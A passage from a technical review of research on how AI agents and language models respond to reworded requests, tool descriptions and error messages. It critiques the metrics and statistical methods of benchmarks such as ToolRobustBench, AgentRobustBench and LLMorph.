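None of these reaches 20%. The surface's largest gap is between 96.88% under the best conditions and 84% under the worst, which is an overestimate of 15%. More repetitions would widen the gap. An agent with an 87.5% chance of success in every run would have a pass^3 of 67%, and its pass@1 would be 31% higher than that. The claim could therefore be true for some tasks run three times, but Gupta ran each setting only twice.

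The same table suggests that chance caused many of the failures. In the travel tasks, both runs succeeded in 75% of pairs, and the single-run success rate was 87.5%. These figures are only possible if each remaining pair had exactly one success, so no pair failed twice. The same is true of support and shopping. If certain wordings reliably misled the agent, some pairs should have failed twice. This is only a hint, because the paper doesn't state which rewording levels the table covers, and the percentages don't fit five tasks per domain. But it is a reason to compare the 14 lost episodes with the ordinary variation between runs before attributing them to wording.

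Gupta also advises developers to expect 70–80% success in real use from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. Applying the largest drop on the surface proportionally to 90% gives 78%, so the upper end of that range is plausible if conditions are as harsh as the worst ones tested, but none of the results supports 70%.

The models are also old. Google Cloud lists Gemini 2.0 Flash as released in February 2025 and retiring on 1 June 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but not yet from its API. Newer models' performance might drop less under the same rewordings, but most of the tasks took only about two to five tool calls, and a misunderstanding would have more time to cause damage in longer tasks.

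## Judging reworded problems by similarity of text: the semantic invariance study

Gupta's verifiers check the final state of a database. When a model only writes an answer, a tester needs another way to decide whether two responses are equivalent. One option is to measure how similar the texts are, as de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues did in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026). They found that one of the smaller models they tested was the most stable. Although the title refers to agentic AI, the models had no tools and solved each problem in a single written response.

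### Nineteen problems in eight versions

The study used 19 multi-step science problems in fields from physics to economics. Each problem had eight versions, illustrated here with an invented example whose answer is 2 seconds.

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity | "Someone drops a ball from 20 m. When does it land? Use g = 10 m/s²." |
| Paraphrase | "A ball falls from a height of 20 m. How long does it take to reach the ground, with g = 10 m/s²?" |
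| Reordered facts | "Use g = 10 m/s². Someone drops a ball from 20 m. When does it land?" |
| Expansion | Adds "Gravity makes the ball speed up as it falls." |
| Contraction | "Fall time from 20 m, g = 10 m/s²?" |
| Academic context | Adds "This question comes from a physics exam." |
| Business context | Adds "A packaging company is running drop tests." |
| Contrastive | Adds "A ball thrown downwards would land sooner." |

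A language model helped write the variants, and the researchers checked them by hand. Neither Gupta nor the Princeton study describes such a check. Seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) answered each version once, at temperature 0.7.

### From two texts to a stability rate

The score takes four steps:

1. An embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, converts the response into a vector, a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions.
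2. The same model converts the reference solution into a vector.
3. The solution score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, a · b / (|a| |b|). It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. The researchers subtract the score for the original problem from the score for the reworded one. If the difference is smaller than 0.05 in either direction, the response counts as stable.

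Suppose a model scores 0.62 on the original ball problem, 0.59 on the paraphrase and 0.54 with the facts reordered. The 0.03 drop on the paraphrase is small enough to count as stable, but the 0.08 drop from reordering the facts is not.

| Model | Solution score | Average size of change | Stability rate | Similarity of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.514 | 0.049 | 79.6% | 0.914 |
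| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.529 | 0.072 | 69.7% | 0.891 |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 0.109 | 67.1% | 0.878 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.470 | 0.107 | 67.1% | 0.783 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 0.143 | 64.5% | 0.772 |
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 0.086 | 50.7% | 0.832 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 0.211 | 27.0% | 0.527 |

The last column compares a model's reasoning on the original problem directly with its reasoning on the reworded one.

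De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust than smaller ones from the same family. Only the Qwen3 pair clearly supports this. The larger gpt-oss model did better than the smaller one on all three measures of robustness. The larger Hermes model had the higher stability rate, but its scores changed more on average.

The study's significance tests don't settle the question either. Its list of significant differences omits Qwen3-30B and Hermes-4-70B, although their stability rates differ by almost 29 percentage points. A test comparing the size of the changes would very likely have detected that difference. The researchers probably compared signed changes, which show whether one model's scores fell more than another's, not whether they varied more.

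### Stable answers may be weak answers

Qwen3-30B was the most stable model but had a much lower solution score than Hermes-4-70B. Among the four models with the highest solution scores, stability fell as the score rose. Qwen3-30B's stability may therefore be partly due to its answers being uniformly weaker. Weak answers don't guarantee stability, however, since the two gpt-oss models had the lowest solution scores and were among the least stable.

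A low solution score may not mean a weak answer, because the score compares whole texts and a correct solution loses points if its layout or method differs from the reference. The results table does not include the share of correct final answers. Qwen3-30B's reasoning was very similar from version to version, which suggests that it wrote much the same text each time, but it could have repeated either a correct method or the same mistake.

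### What the stability rate includes

The seven stability rates almost certainly include the unchanged problems as well as the reworded ones. Seven kinds of rewording and 19 problems make 133 comparisons, but none of the rates matches a whole number out of 133. All of them match a whole number out of 152, which is the total if the unchanged version of each problem is counted as an eighth (19 × 8). Qwen3-30B's rate, for example, is 121/152, and Hermes-4-70B's is 77/152.

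If each model answered each version only once, the unchanged version and the original are the same run. Their scores then cannot differ, so 19 comparisons per model automatically count as stable. Removing them would lower Qwen3-30B's rate to 76.7% and Hermes-4-70B's to 43.6%, without changing the ranking. If the researchers ran the originals twice, those 19 comparisons would show how much scores vary by chance, and a separate rate for them would be valuable. At temperature 0.7, some of the measured instability in the other versions must come from chance.

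The rates also include the contrastive versions. The abstract lists these among eight "semantic-preserving" transformations, but according to the methods section they don't strictly preserve meaning and serve as a control. One of the study's main findings is that contrastive wording lowered every model's average score. It also affects the overall comparison, since it lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by 0.449 on average. The average size of change covers seven kinds of rewording, so this one contributed at least 0.449/7 = 0.064, or 45% of the model's overall figure of 0.143.

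A lower score here may not mean worse reasoning. A model that answers "2 seconds" and then explains why a thrown ball lands sooner has solved the problem, but the explanation makes its text differ more from the reference. The limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) per response could have a similar effect by cutting off one long response before the final answer and leaving another intact.

### How similarity scores hide and create inconsistency

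Embeddings often miss the details that make an answer right or wrong. Two solutions to the ball problem, for example, could be identical except that one says "2 seconds" and the other says "20 seconds". *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on numerical details in text and found an average accuracy of 54%, where guessing would give 50%. In 19 of the 24 models tested in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), similarity depended more on how numbers were written than on their values.

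Negation causes a similar problem. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one raised it to 0.98. With such a measure, "I have refunded the fare" and "I have not refunded the fare" could be scored as equivalent.

The stability rate can also miss a difference between two responses, because it compares each one with the reference and not with the other. For example, if the reference vector points east, and one answer points 60° north of it and the other 60° south, both score cos 60° = 0.5. The change is zero, so the pair counts as stable even though the answers are 120° apart. The study's direct comparison of reasoning would reveal this difference, but it uses the same kind of embedding and would still miss a wrong number.

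Similarity scores can also make consistent answers look inconsistent. Two correct solutions may differ in length or method, and a change of 0.05 in the score is enough for a response to count as "unstable". Each problem in the study came with a reference answer, so the researchers could also have compared the final answers, much as an end-state check looks at the result and ignores the steps an agent took.

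### What LLMorph found

LLMorph, the tool Cho and colleagues used to run 560,000 metamorphic tests, uses a similar embedding model to compare free-text answers. It treats two answers as equivalent if their similarity is above 0.8. As Terragni notes, the similarity score then becomes part of the test's standard of correctness.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them. The violation rate averaged 18% but ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. GPT-4 had the lowest overall rate, at 14%. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o. Asked which geological features glaciers form, using only a short text that didn't contain the answer, the model correctly replied "unknown". When the tool added random spaces to the input, the model replied "cirque", which the text describes as the place where a glacier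 forms.

The false alarms, about 40% of the violations checked by hand, had several causes:

- **The change altered the input too much or too little.** This was the most common cause. One simulated misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which left a question about Chile's capital barely readable. A change can also be too small, if the relation expects the answer to differ.
- **The similarity score missed an equivalence.** In question answering, 31% of false alarms came from a failure to match "unknown" with another way of saying the same thing.
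- **More than one answer was correct.** Asked how Charles II was related to Charles I, a model could reasonably answer "son" or "successor". Such cases made up 24% of false alarms in tests about relations between people or things.

Running the tests again removes only some of these errors. The researchers repeated about 99,000 violated tests until each had ten runs, and 62% failed at least six times. The rest failed five times or fewer, so chance played a large part. But among tests where the altered input had caused a false alarm, 46% failed all ten times, so a false alarm from a bad paraphrase can look like a consistent fault.

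The tests also missed many errors. In question answering, the original answer was wrong in about 24% of tests, but in most of those (21% of all tests) the model still satisfied the relation because its answers were consistently wrong, or at least looked similar enough to pass.

### The case that prompt sensitivity is an artefact

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording found in earlier research comes from rigid scoring rather than from the models themselves. They tested seven models on six question benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which changed the instructions and the format of the answer options but not the questions.

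The researchers first used conventional scoring. For multiple-choice questions, they checked which option the model rated most probable, without reading a written answer. For questions about stories, they counted the words each answer shared with the reference answer, so "fifty years" got only half marks if the reference answer was "50 years". They then gave each written answer and the correct answer to a language model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and asked whether the two matched.

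On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the harder benchmark GPQA, the correlation rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. On a mathematics benchmark, rules that recognised equivalent expressions worked about as well as the judge.

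This is good evidence that rigid scoring can exaggerate changes in average accuracy. But, as with the invented agent C, a stable average can hide gains and losses on individual questions. Hua and colleagues also had people mark answers from one model per benchmark, for 50 questions under all 12 templates. The last column below is calculated from their agreement statistic, Fleiss' kappa. For right-or-wrong results, 1 − kappa is the share of total variance that lies between templates on the same question.

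| Benchmark | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates | Variance within questions |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% | 21% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% | 23% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% | 28% |
| MATH | 68% | 21% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% | 27% |
| GPQA | 52% | 33% |

Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact, but on GPQA, nearly half the questions had at least one template that changed the result. Some of this variance comes from marking errors and chance, although the models always chose the most probable next word. The shares are still not far below the roughly one-quarter to one-half that Romanou and colleagues attribute to changes in the prompt.

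Part of that larger share may come from answer formats. Romanou and colleagues asked for the letter of the correct option in their multiple-choice tests. The worst kind of padding, such as extra blank lines or quotation marks, lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 21.6 percentage points but that of Claude Opus 4.5 by only 1.9. Padding may have disrupted the smaller model's answer format more than its knowledge. The effect of typing errors is harder to explain this way, because they lowered accuracy in every model. In paraphrase tests, most models lost about one point or less, although GPT-5 lost 5.7 when given little time to reason.

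### Judges are sensitive to wording too

A judge is itself a language model, so its verdicts may depend on how the tester words its instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested this directly in response to Hua and colleagues. They gave 25 judges the same items under two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated one instruction unchanged. The effect of wording is then

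agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical repeats

Rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, by about 6 points when they judged whether a statement was true, and by 3 to 5 points when they chose the better of two texts. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, only the losses for coherence and truth clearly exceeded the researchers' threshold of 2 points. No independent reviewer confirmed that the paired instructions called for the same judgement.

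These results don't overturn the artefact argument. Hua and colleagues' judge was given the correct answer and used the same instructions for all 12 templates on a given benchmark. Its verdicts also agreed closely with those of human markers, except on questions about stories. The judge's sensitivity to its instructions therefore can't explain why the variation between templates fell. That sensitivity matters more when two research teams word their judging instructions differently and then compare scores.

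Bellibatlu and colleagues also found that subtracting run noise can make an erratic judge look stable. When DeepSeek V4 Flash rated coherence, its ratings matched 67% of the time under identical instructions and 62% under reworded ones. The difference is only about 5 points, but the ratings changed 33% of the time even without rewording. The researchers therefore don't interpret the difference when agreement under identical instructions is below 90%. For the same reason, an agent can look insensitive to wording when its results vary widely between identical runs.

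## Changing how tools are described while their function stays the same

Most of the studies so far changed the words of a request or question. During a run, however, an agent reads much more than the request. It sees the names and descriptions of its tools before it acts, fills in labelled arguments when it calls one, and reads a reply after each call. Here are some invented changes for the airline agent:

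| What the agent does | Original text | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a tool by name | "cancel_booking" | "void_reservation" |
| Picks a tool by description | "Cancels a booking." | "Ends a reservation the customer no longer wants." |
| Fills in an argument | "booking_id: 4471" | "reservation_number: 4471" |
| Reads the reply | "status: cancelled" | "state: no longer active" |

A reworded tool description affects every customer whose request needs that tool, not just the one customer who words a request oddly. The Princeton study's environment test covered some changes of this kind, and Raj and colleagues also altered agents' environments.

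Several newer benchmarks test changes to tool text in more detail, but many of these changes also remove information or add something false, which can make the task itself harder.

### ToolRobustBench

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) includes 40 tools that always return the same result for the same arguments. Its main experiment uses 16 of them, with 48 tasks and seven models. In one task, the user asks for the metro route from a hotel to an exhibition, "not just the time". The agent has to choose "calculate_route" over the similar "estimate_travel_time", fill in three arguments and return the route record. Each task needs only one tool call, so small errors can't build up over many steps.

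The researchers altered the text in four places: the tools' names and descriptions, the request, the tool's reply, and the messages about faults while a tool runs. These four families contain 14 kinds of change, each at three strengths. The kinds differ in what they do to the information the agent needs:

| Effect on the information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Keeps it | A readable new tool name, an indirectly phrased request, reordered fields in a reply |
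| Removes some of it | A more abstract tool description, a vague quantity in the request, missing fields in a reply |
| Adds something misleading | Tools with near-identical names, a contradictory request, an outdated value in a reply |

Only the first row tests variant consistency. The published averages combine the rows, but most of the light changes belong to the first row. The next table gives success rates averaged over the seven models, calculated from each model's results.

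| Text altered | Unaltered | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | 99.4% | 99.5% | 91.9% | 84.1% |
| Request | 98.8% | 95.8% | 86.6% | 49.4% |
| Tool's reply | 95.5% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 21.6% |
| Fault messages | 97.9% | 95.4% | 60.3% | 50.6% |

Light changes to tool names and descriptions did no measurable harm. Agents still succeeded in 84% of cases under heavy changes, which include names that look like internal codes. Heavy changes to requests did far more damage, but they include contradictions and vague wording that might also confuse a person.

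The models' rankings depend on which text changed. The table below averages the three strengths.

| Model | Tool names and descriptions | Request | Tool's reply | Fault messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.8% | 78.5% | 56.8% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6% | 80.9% | 51.2% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.6% | 78.1% | 50.3% | 70.8% |
| Qwen Plus | 93.1% | 80.2% | 38.0% | 71.3% |
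| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.0% | 74.8% | 48.1% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95.8% | 78.3% | 31.9% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 64.8% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash came second with altered tool names and descriptions but last with altered tool replies. The low score with altered replies may be partly unrelated to the changes. Each family had its own runs of the 48 unaltered tasks, and the model solved 98–100% of them in three families but only 75% in the tool-reply family. Chance or that family's different procedure could explain the gap.

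### Why altered replies look so damaging

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of all seven models is handling tool replies, but two of the four kinds of altered reply make this conclusion less certain.

One kind of change renames the fields of a tool's reply, reorders them or nests them differently, without removing any information. Agents succeeded only 46% of the time with these replies, compared with about 61% on average when replies contained wrong values or competing results. It would be strange if new labels caused more trouble than false data, so the scoring may be responsible. The expected result is still the original record, so an agent that reports the right distance under its new label could fail.

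The other kind of change removes fields, and agents succeeded in only 14% of these cases. Zheng and colleagues asked a person to judge 60 of the altered replies. The person could recover at least part of the original answer from all the lightly altered replies, 70% of the medium ones and 35% of the heavy ones. They take this as evidence that the tasks are not systematically impossible, but the results for the heavy changes suggest the opposite, since 13 of those 20 replies no longer contained even part of the answer. A partial answer also wouldn't have satisfied the scoring program.

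The fault messages also change what the agent has to do. It must report the state of the call, whether to retry, the type of failure and the final result, and get all of them right. Part of the drop in that family comes from these added requirements.

### Finding the step where a call first went wrong

ToolRobustBench also tries to locate the cause of each failure. It divides a call into choosing a tool, understanding its format, filling in the arguments and handling the reply, with overall success as a fifth measure. A program checks these in a fixed order and records the first visible error. It then works backwards from that error to look for the cause, using rules for each family about which errors can lead to others.

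Suppose new tool names lead the agent to call "estimate_travel_time" for the metro trip and fill in arguments to suit that tool. The arguments look wrong, but the program can trace the failure back to the choice of tool. After tracing failures this way, the program attributed 89% of those with altered tool names and descriptions to choosing the wrong tool. The 89% figure depends partly on the program's rules, because 35% of these failures had a different visible error.

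To test the diagnosis, Zheng and colleagues checked whether correcting the suspected error would make the task succeed, and it did in 71 of 98 failures. In 48 of the 98, however, the program had found only one error, so correcting it was bound to work. Of the other 50, the correction fixed 23.

In a second, more convincing test, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 mini a readable alias next to each altered tool name, and its successes rose from 21 to 30 out of 30. For altered requests, the diagnosis also pointed to the choice of tool, but they told the model to reason carefully about the arguments, and its successes stayed at 21 out of 30. The alias result confirms that the altered names caused those failures, though an alias isn't a general fix because it largely reverses the original change.

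The researchers also applied two changes from different families at once. At medium strength, agents succeeded in 44.8% of cases with both changes, compared with 62.1% with the more harmful change alone and a calculated 88.7% with the other alone. If the two changes caused failures independently, the combined success rate would be roughly 0.621 × 0.887 = 55%, so they seem to make each other worse at this strength. At heavy strength, the same calculation gives 21%, close to the observed 20.0%.

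### AgentRobustBench and paraphrased tool descriptions

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separated plain rewording from other changes more clearly. It took 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks and applied 22 kinds of change, each based on a reported software fault or a published study. The 21 models tested were mostly small open ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's o4-mini. Again, each task tests a single request rather than a long run.

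Four of the 22 changes alter wording alone. The average losses below are calculated from the results for each model.

| Change | Average loss, 21 models | Loss, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in the request | 7.7 points | 9.0 points |
| Paraphrased request | 2.1 points | 8.5 points |
| Paraphrased tool descriptions | 0.3 points | gain of 1.0 point |
| Paraphrased argument descriptions | 0.7 points | 3.0 points |

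As in the Brittlebench tests, typing errors did more harm than paraphrases. Paraphrased tool descriptions made almost no difference to the average. One reason may be that most tasks offered only about three to eight tools, so the right one was easy to find. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which the wording of a tool's description changed how often models chose it by up to a factor of ten.

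Zhou and colleagues also checked whether these four changes preserved the meaning of the text. They sampled about 50 pairs of original and altered text for each change and used GPT-5.4 to rate each pair from 1 (a different intent) to 5 (identical). The average ratings ranged from 4.72 for argument descriptions to 5.00 for paraphrased requests, and no pair scored 1 or 2.

A score of 3 means that an argument or condition became ambiguous, so the task may still have changed. Three of the 46 argument descriptions got this score. In one, "standard deviation" became "variance measure", which could lead a careful agent to enter the wrong number. One set of typing errors also altered the names of a patient and a doctor, although the instructions prohibited changes to names. The audit found no badly altered pairs among 50, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. No person checked the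 ratings, and the audit didn't cover the other 18 kinds of change.

### A tool the agent stopped calling

Paraphrasing a tool's description can change what an agent does on a single task, even though the average effect is near zero. In one case, a user asked the agent to book a meeting with all employees of the company Tencent who weren't travelling, and to make only one tool call. The only real tool available was "OrganizationMembers", which lists the members of an organisation. Its name and function were the same in both runs. With the original description, the small model ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that it couldn't book the meeting directly and fetched the list of members, which is correct according to the benchmark. With the paraphrased description, it noted that the tool couldn't filter out people who were travelling, and made no call.

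This model completed 127 of the 199 tasks with the original descriptions and 127 with the paraphrased ones. It completed the Tencent task only with the original descriptions, so it must have completed at least one other task only with the paraphrased ones. The average change was zero, but at least two tasks had different results.

The case is weaker evidence about this particular paraphrase. The model ran once with each description, and repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero. Also, no single call can book the meeting, so declining to call the tool is defensible, and a small change in wording could easily change the model's decision.

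Zhou and colleagues could have counted such reversals for every model, since the same tasks appear in both conditions. Instead, they calculated margins of error as if the two sets of results were independent samples, which gives each loss from rewording a margin of about ±9 points. If only a few tasks had different results after rewording, comparing the results task by task would give a much narrower margin.

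### Changes that move the correct answer

The largest losses in AgentRobustBench come from changes that go beyond wording. Zhou and colleagues report average losses of about 40 points from misleading information about similar tools, and about 30 points from errors after the first call. A test in the first group might add "Please use a cost-effective option" to the request, along with a second tool whose name suggests low cost but whose description states a higher cost. The agent has to trust the description over the name. This is a useful test of judgement, but the added words change what the user is asking for.

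Two tests in this group have a more serious flaw. They add a tool with an abbreviated name and accept only that tool as correct, although the original is still available and nothing in the request rules it out. For the question "What is the capital of Brazil?", an agent fails if it calls the original "country_info.capital" instead of the new "cou_info.cap". These two tests make up 288 of the group's 696 cases. Without them, o4-mini's loss shrinks from 33 points to 13.

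The comparison with unaltered tasks is also uneven, because the success rate on unaltered tasks covers all 199, while most tests with added or misleading tools apply to only 102 to 144 of them. One 32-billion-parameter model did slightly better with extra tools of the same name. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra tools helped it distinguish between options, but the tasks included in that test may also have been easier. The four rewording tests use all 199 tasks, so they don't have this problem.

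### Training on altered tasks

Zhou and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 3,900 examples, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct tool calls. The examples covered 16 of the 22 kinds of change, leaving out the six kinds of error that follow a call. The researchers compared this model with a public model trained by the same method on ordinary examples. The table also includes the starting model, which had neither kind of training.

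| Success rate on | Starting model | Ordinary examples | Altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered tasks | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| All altered tasks | 39.0% | 40.4% | 46.3% |
| Typing errors | 55.8% | 56.3% | 60.3% |
| Paraphrased requests | 59.3% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Paraphrased tool descriptions | 62.3% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Added tools | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading tool information | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
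| Errors after the first call | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Training on altered examples raised overall success on altered tasks by about 6 points without lowering it on unaltered ones. Almost all of the gain came on tasks with misleading tool information or errors after the first call. Paraphrases had hardly lowered average success before this training, so the experiment can't show whether the training makes results more consistent across wordings. To measure that, the researchers would have to count how many individual tasks still had different results when paraphrased.

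The model improved on errors after a call even though it never practised them. It gave up without a second call in about 240 cases, compared with 380 for the model trained on ordinary examples. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a more persistent habit of retrying. The gain is about half as large when measured against the starting model, because ordinary training had lowered success on these errors from 37.1% to 32.3%.

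Agents handle a change better after training on the same kind of change than after training on other kinds. In a separate test, training on reworded text and added tools raised the success rate with misleading tool information from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that included misleading information raised it to 30.3%.

### Tools that change after an agent is in use

Renaming a tool's argument may break an agent that previously worked. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) imitated such updates and counted the tasks that agents could no longer complete. They added outdated examples to tool descriptions, renamed or reordered arguments, and added tools with overlapping descriptions. Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted 300 tasks based on conversations and 200 based on single requests. The changes were stronger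 in the single-request tasks.

They also tested a repair program that checks whether a call names an available tool and has the required arguments. If not, the program sends the model a list of the errors and asks for a corrected call.

| | 300 conversation tasks | 200 single requests |
|---|---|---|
| Success after the changes | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| Success with repair | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| Tasks solved before the changes but not after | 22 | 45 |
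| Of these, tasks rescued by repair | 19 | 33 |

A second attempt without any error report barely helped. In separate runs, it reached 72.7% on the conversation tasks and 61.0% on the single requests. The repair program didn't break any tasks that the model still solved, but this was almost guaranteed because the program doesn't change valid calls. For the same reason, it can't catch a valid call to the wrong tool, though there were only two such calls among the 67 newly failed tasks.

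Added tools caused most of the performance loss, and changed descriptions and arguments caused less. AgentRobustBench likewise found that paraphrasing descriptions had small effects. An extra tool with an overlapping description gives the agent a new way to make a mistake, so the losses from added tools are not due to wording alone.

The third row of the table is close to a measure of variant consistency because it follows each task from one version to the other, but chance still affects it. An earlier set of runs, with a different repair method, had 18 and 35 newly failed tasks instead of 22 and 45. The repair method can't affect results before repair, so ordinary variation between runs probably explains much of the difference.

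### The same error in a different place

Variation can also occur in the middle of a run, when a tool fails. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied how an agent's next action depends on the way the conversation presents the error in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

They distinguished errors by the right response. After a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call. If the error names a wrong value, the agent should correct it, and if permission is missing, it should stop and tell the user. For each of these, the researchers wrote a sentence of advice, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." They then compared five forms of the conversation:

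| Failed call and error | Added text |
|---|---|
| Kept | None |
| Kept | Advice at the end of the tool's error message |
| Removed | Note with advice, usually at the end of the user's earlier message |
| Kept | The same note in a new user message |
| Removed | The same note in a new user message |

The note repeats the failed call, its arguments and the error, so the last three forms contain the same text about the failure. They differ in where that text appears and whether the original exchange remains. The comparisons among these three forms are the ones relevant to consistency. The first two forms differ in content, since only one of them includes advice.

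When the failed exchange was removed from the conversation, Llama models had severe trouble stopping when they should have. Keeping the exchange and adding the note in a new user message avoided this. Averaged over the artificial test cases, that form was at most a set margin worse than removing the exchange, but it wasn't the best for every model.

Woo and colleagues built the form with the kept exchange into the software that runs the models. On explicit errors in ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, it raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. They found no measurable gain on another benchmark of 24 longer tasks. The ToolMaze figures compare the new form with the unchanged conversation, so they include the benefit of the advice.

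This study controls for chance better than the others. The software always produces the same output for the same input, so a different next action must come from the changed conversation. But if a model is almost evenly split between retrying and stopping, any small edit might change its choice. A single reversal is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a particular form of presentation, and showing an effect requires a pattern across many cases.

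When a tool returns an error about invalid or expired credentials, AgentRobustBench gives credit only if the agent makes another correct tool call. By Woo and colleagues' standard, an agent that lacks permission should instead stop and tell the user. The o4-mini model succeeded in 62.3% of cases after a timeout but only 9.5% after the credentials error, and some of the credentials failures may have been sensible decisions to stop.

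### Following individual tasks

None of these studies fully measures variant consistency, which requires counting changes task by task and comparing them with the changes that chance alone would cause. Chattopadhyay and colleagues count newly failed tasks but don't subtract the failures expected by chance. Woo and colleagues remove the effect of chance and compare responses to the same failure, but only for the next action. ToolRobustBench and AgentRobustBench report averages, although both pair every altered task with its unaltered original and could report how many outcomes reversed.

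SEATauBench, a 2026 benchmark that moves τ-bench into Southeast Asian languages in stages, reports the ratio of pass^q (pass^k for q runs) to pass@1. This ratio depends partly on the success rate. If an agent has the same chance p of succeeding at every task, the ratio is p^(q − 1), so with four runs it is 0.51 at a success rate of 80% and 0.22 at 60%. A translation that makes every task somewhat harder therefore lowers the ratio as well as the average success rate.

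The ratio also describes repeated runs within one version of the tasks. Suppose an agent attempts the same ten tasks in two languages, and in every run it completes only tasks 1 to 6 in one language and only tasks 5 to 10 in the other. Its success rate is 60% and its ratio is a perfect 1 in each language, but the agent completes only tasks 5 and 6 in both.

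## Comparing whole sequences of actions: the statistical tests of Raj and colleagues

Rewording a request can change an agent's actions even when the result stays the same. Raj and colleagues count how often an agent's results agree across versions of a task, compare its trajectories action by action, and propose a statistical test for each. Their test for results has a basic flaw, but their test for trajectories compares reworded runs with repeated runs of the original, which is the comparison a measure of variant consistency needs.

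### Two agents on three benchmarks

The two agents were GPT-5-mini in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding agents, and Kimi-K2 in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. The researchers ran each prompt three times.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent does | Changes to the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Fixes a reported fault in real software | Issue text moved to an issue tracker |
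| Spider2-DBT | 64 | Transforms data in a database | Reordered or translated column headings, new time formats |
| BFCL | 500 | Picks a function and fills in its arguments | Irrelevant functions added, answer in XML instead of JSON |

JSON and XML are text formats for structured data. The researchers also changed the instructions themselves by paraphrasing them, translating them into another language and back, adding typing errors and inserting irrelevant text. BFCL tasks take about six turns, but tasks in the other two benchmarks take 30–80, far more than in ReliabilityBench or the tool benchmarks.

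### Average agreement between results

For a task with an original version and n variants, the output measure is

U = average of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs of results

where k is a similarity between 0 and 1. In the experiments, k is 1 if both runs succeed or both fail, and 0 otherwise. This is pairwise agreement, extended from repeated runs to different versions of a task. An original and three variants make six pairs. If one of the four runs fails, three pairs agree and U is 0.5. If two fail, only two pairs agree and U is 0.33. The benchmark's score is the average of U over tasks.

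U does not isolate variant consistency. The theory behind the measure assumes that an agent's results have the same distribution for every version of a task, which would mean that wording has no effect and U measures only run noise. If that assumption is false, U mixes run noise with the effect of wording.

### Comparing two lists of actions

Suppose the airline agent completes the refund request with the five actions below, but handles two reworded versions differently. The last two columns give each run's similarity to the original run, where 1 means no difference.

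| Run | Actions | Action mix | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Look up, check, confirm, cancel, refund | | |
| Variant 1 | Check, look up, confirm, cancel, refund | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Variant 2 | Look up, check, look up, cancel, refund | 0.65 | 0.80 |

**Action mix.** Jensen–Shannon distance compares how large a share of each run every type of action takes up, and ignores order. If p and q are an action's shares in the two runs and m is their average, the distance is the square root of

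½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Variant 1 uses the same actions as the original, so the distance is 0. In variant 2, "look up" rises from 20% to 40% of the run and "confirm" falls from 20% to 0%. The sum is 0.125 and the distance is 0.35, which gives a similarity of 0.65.

**Order.** Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer list gives a value between 0 and 1, and subtracting that value from 1 gives the similarity. Variant 1 needs two edits for a list of five, so its similarity is 0.60. Variant 2 needs one edit, so its similarity is 0.80.

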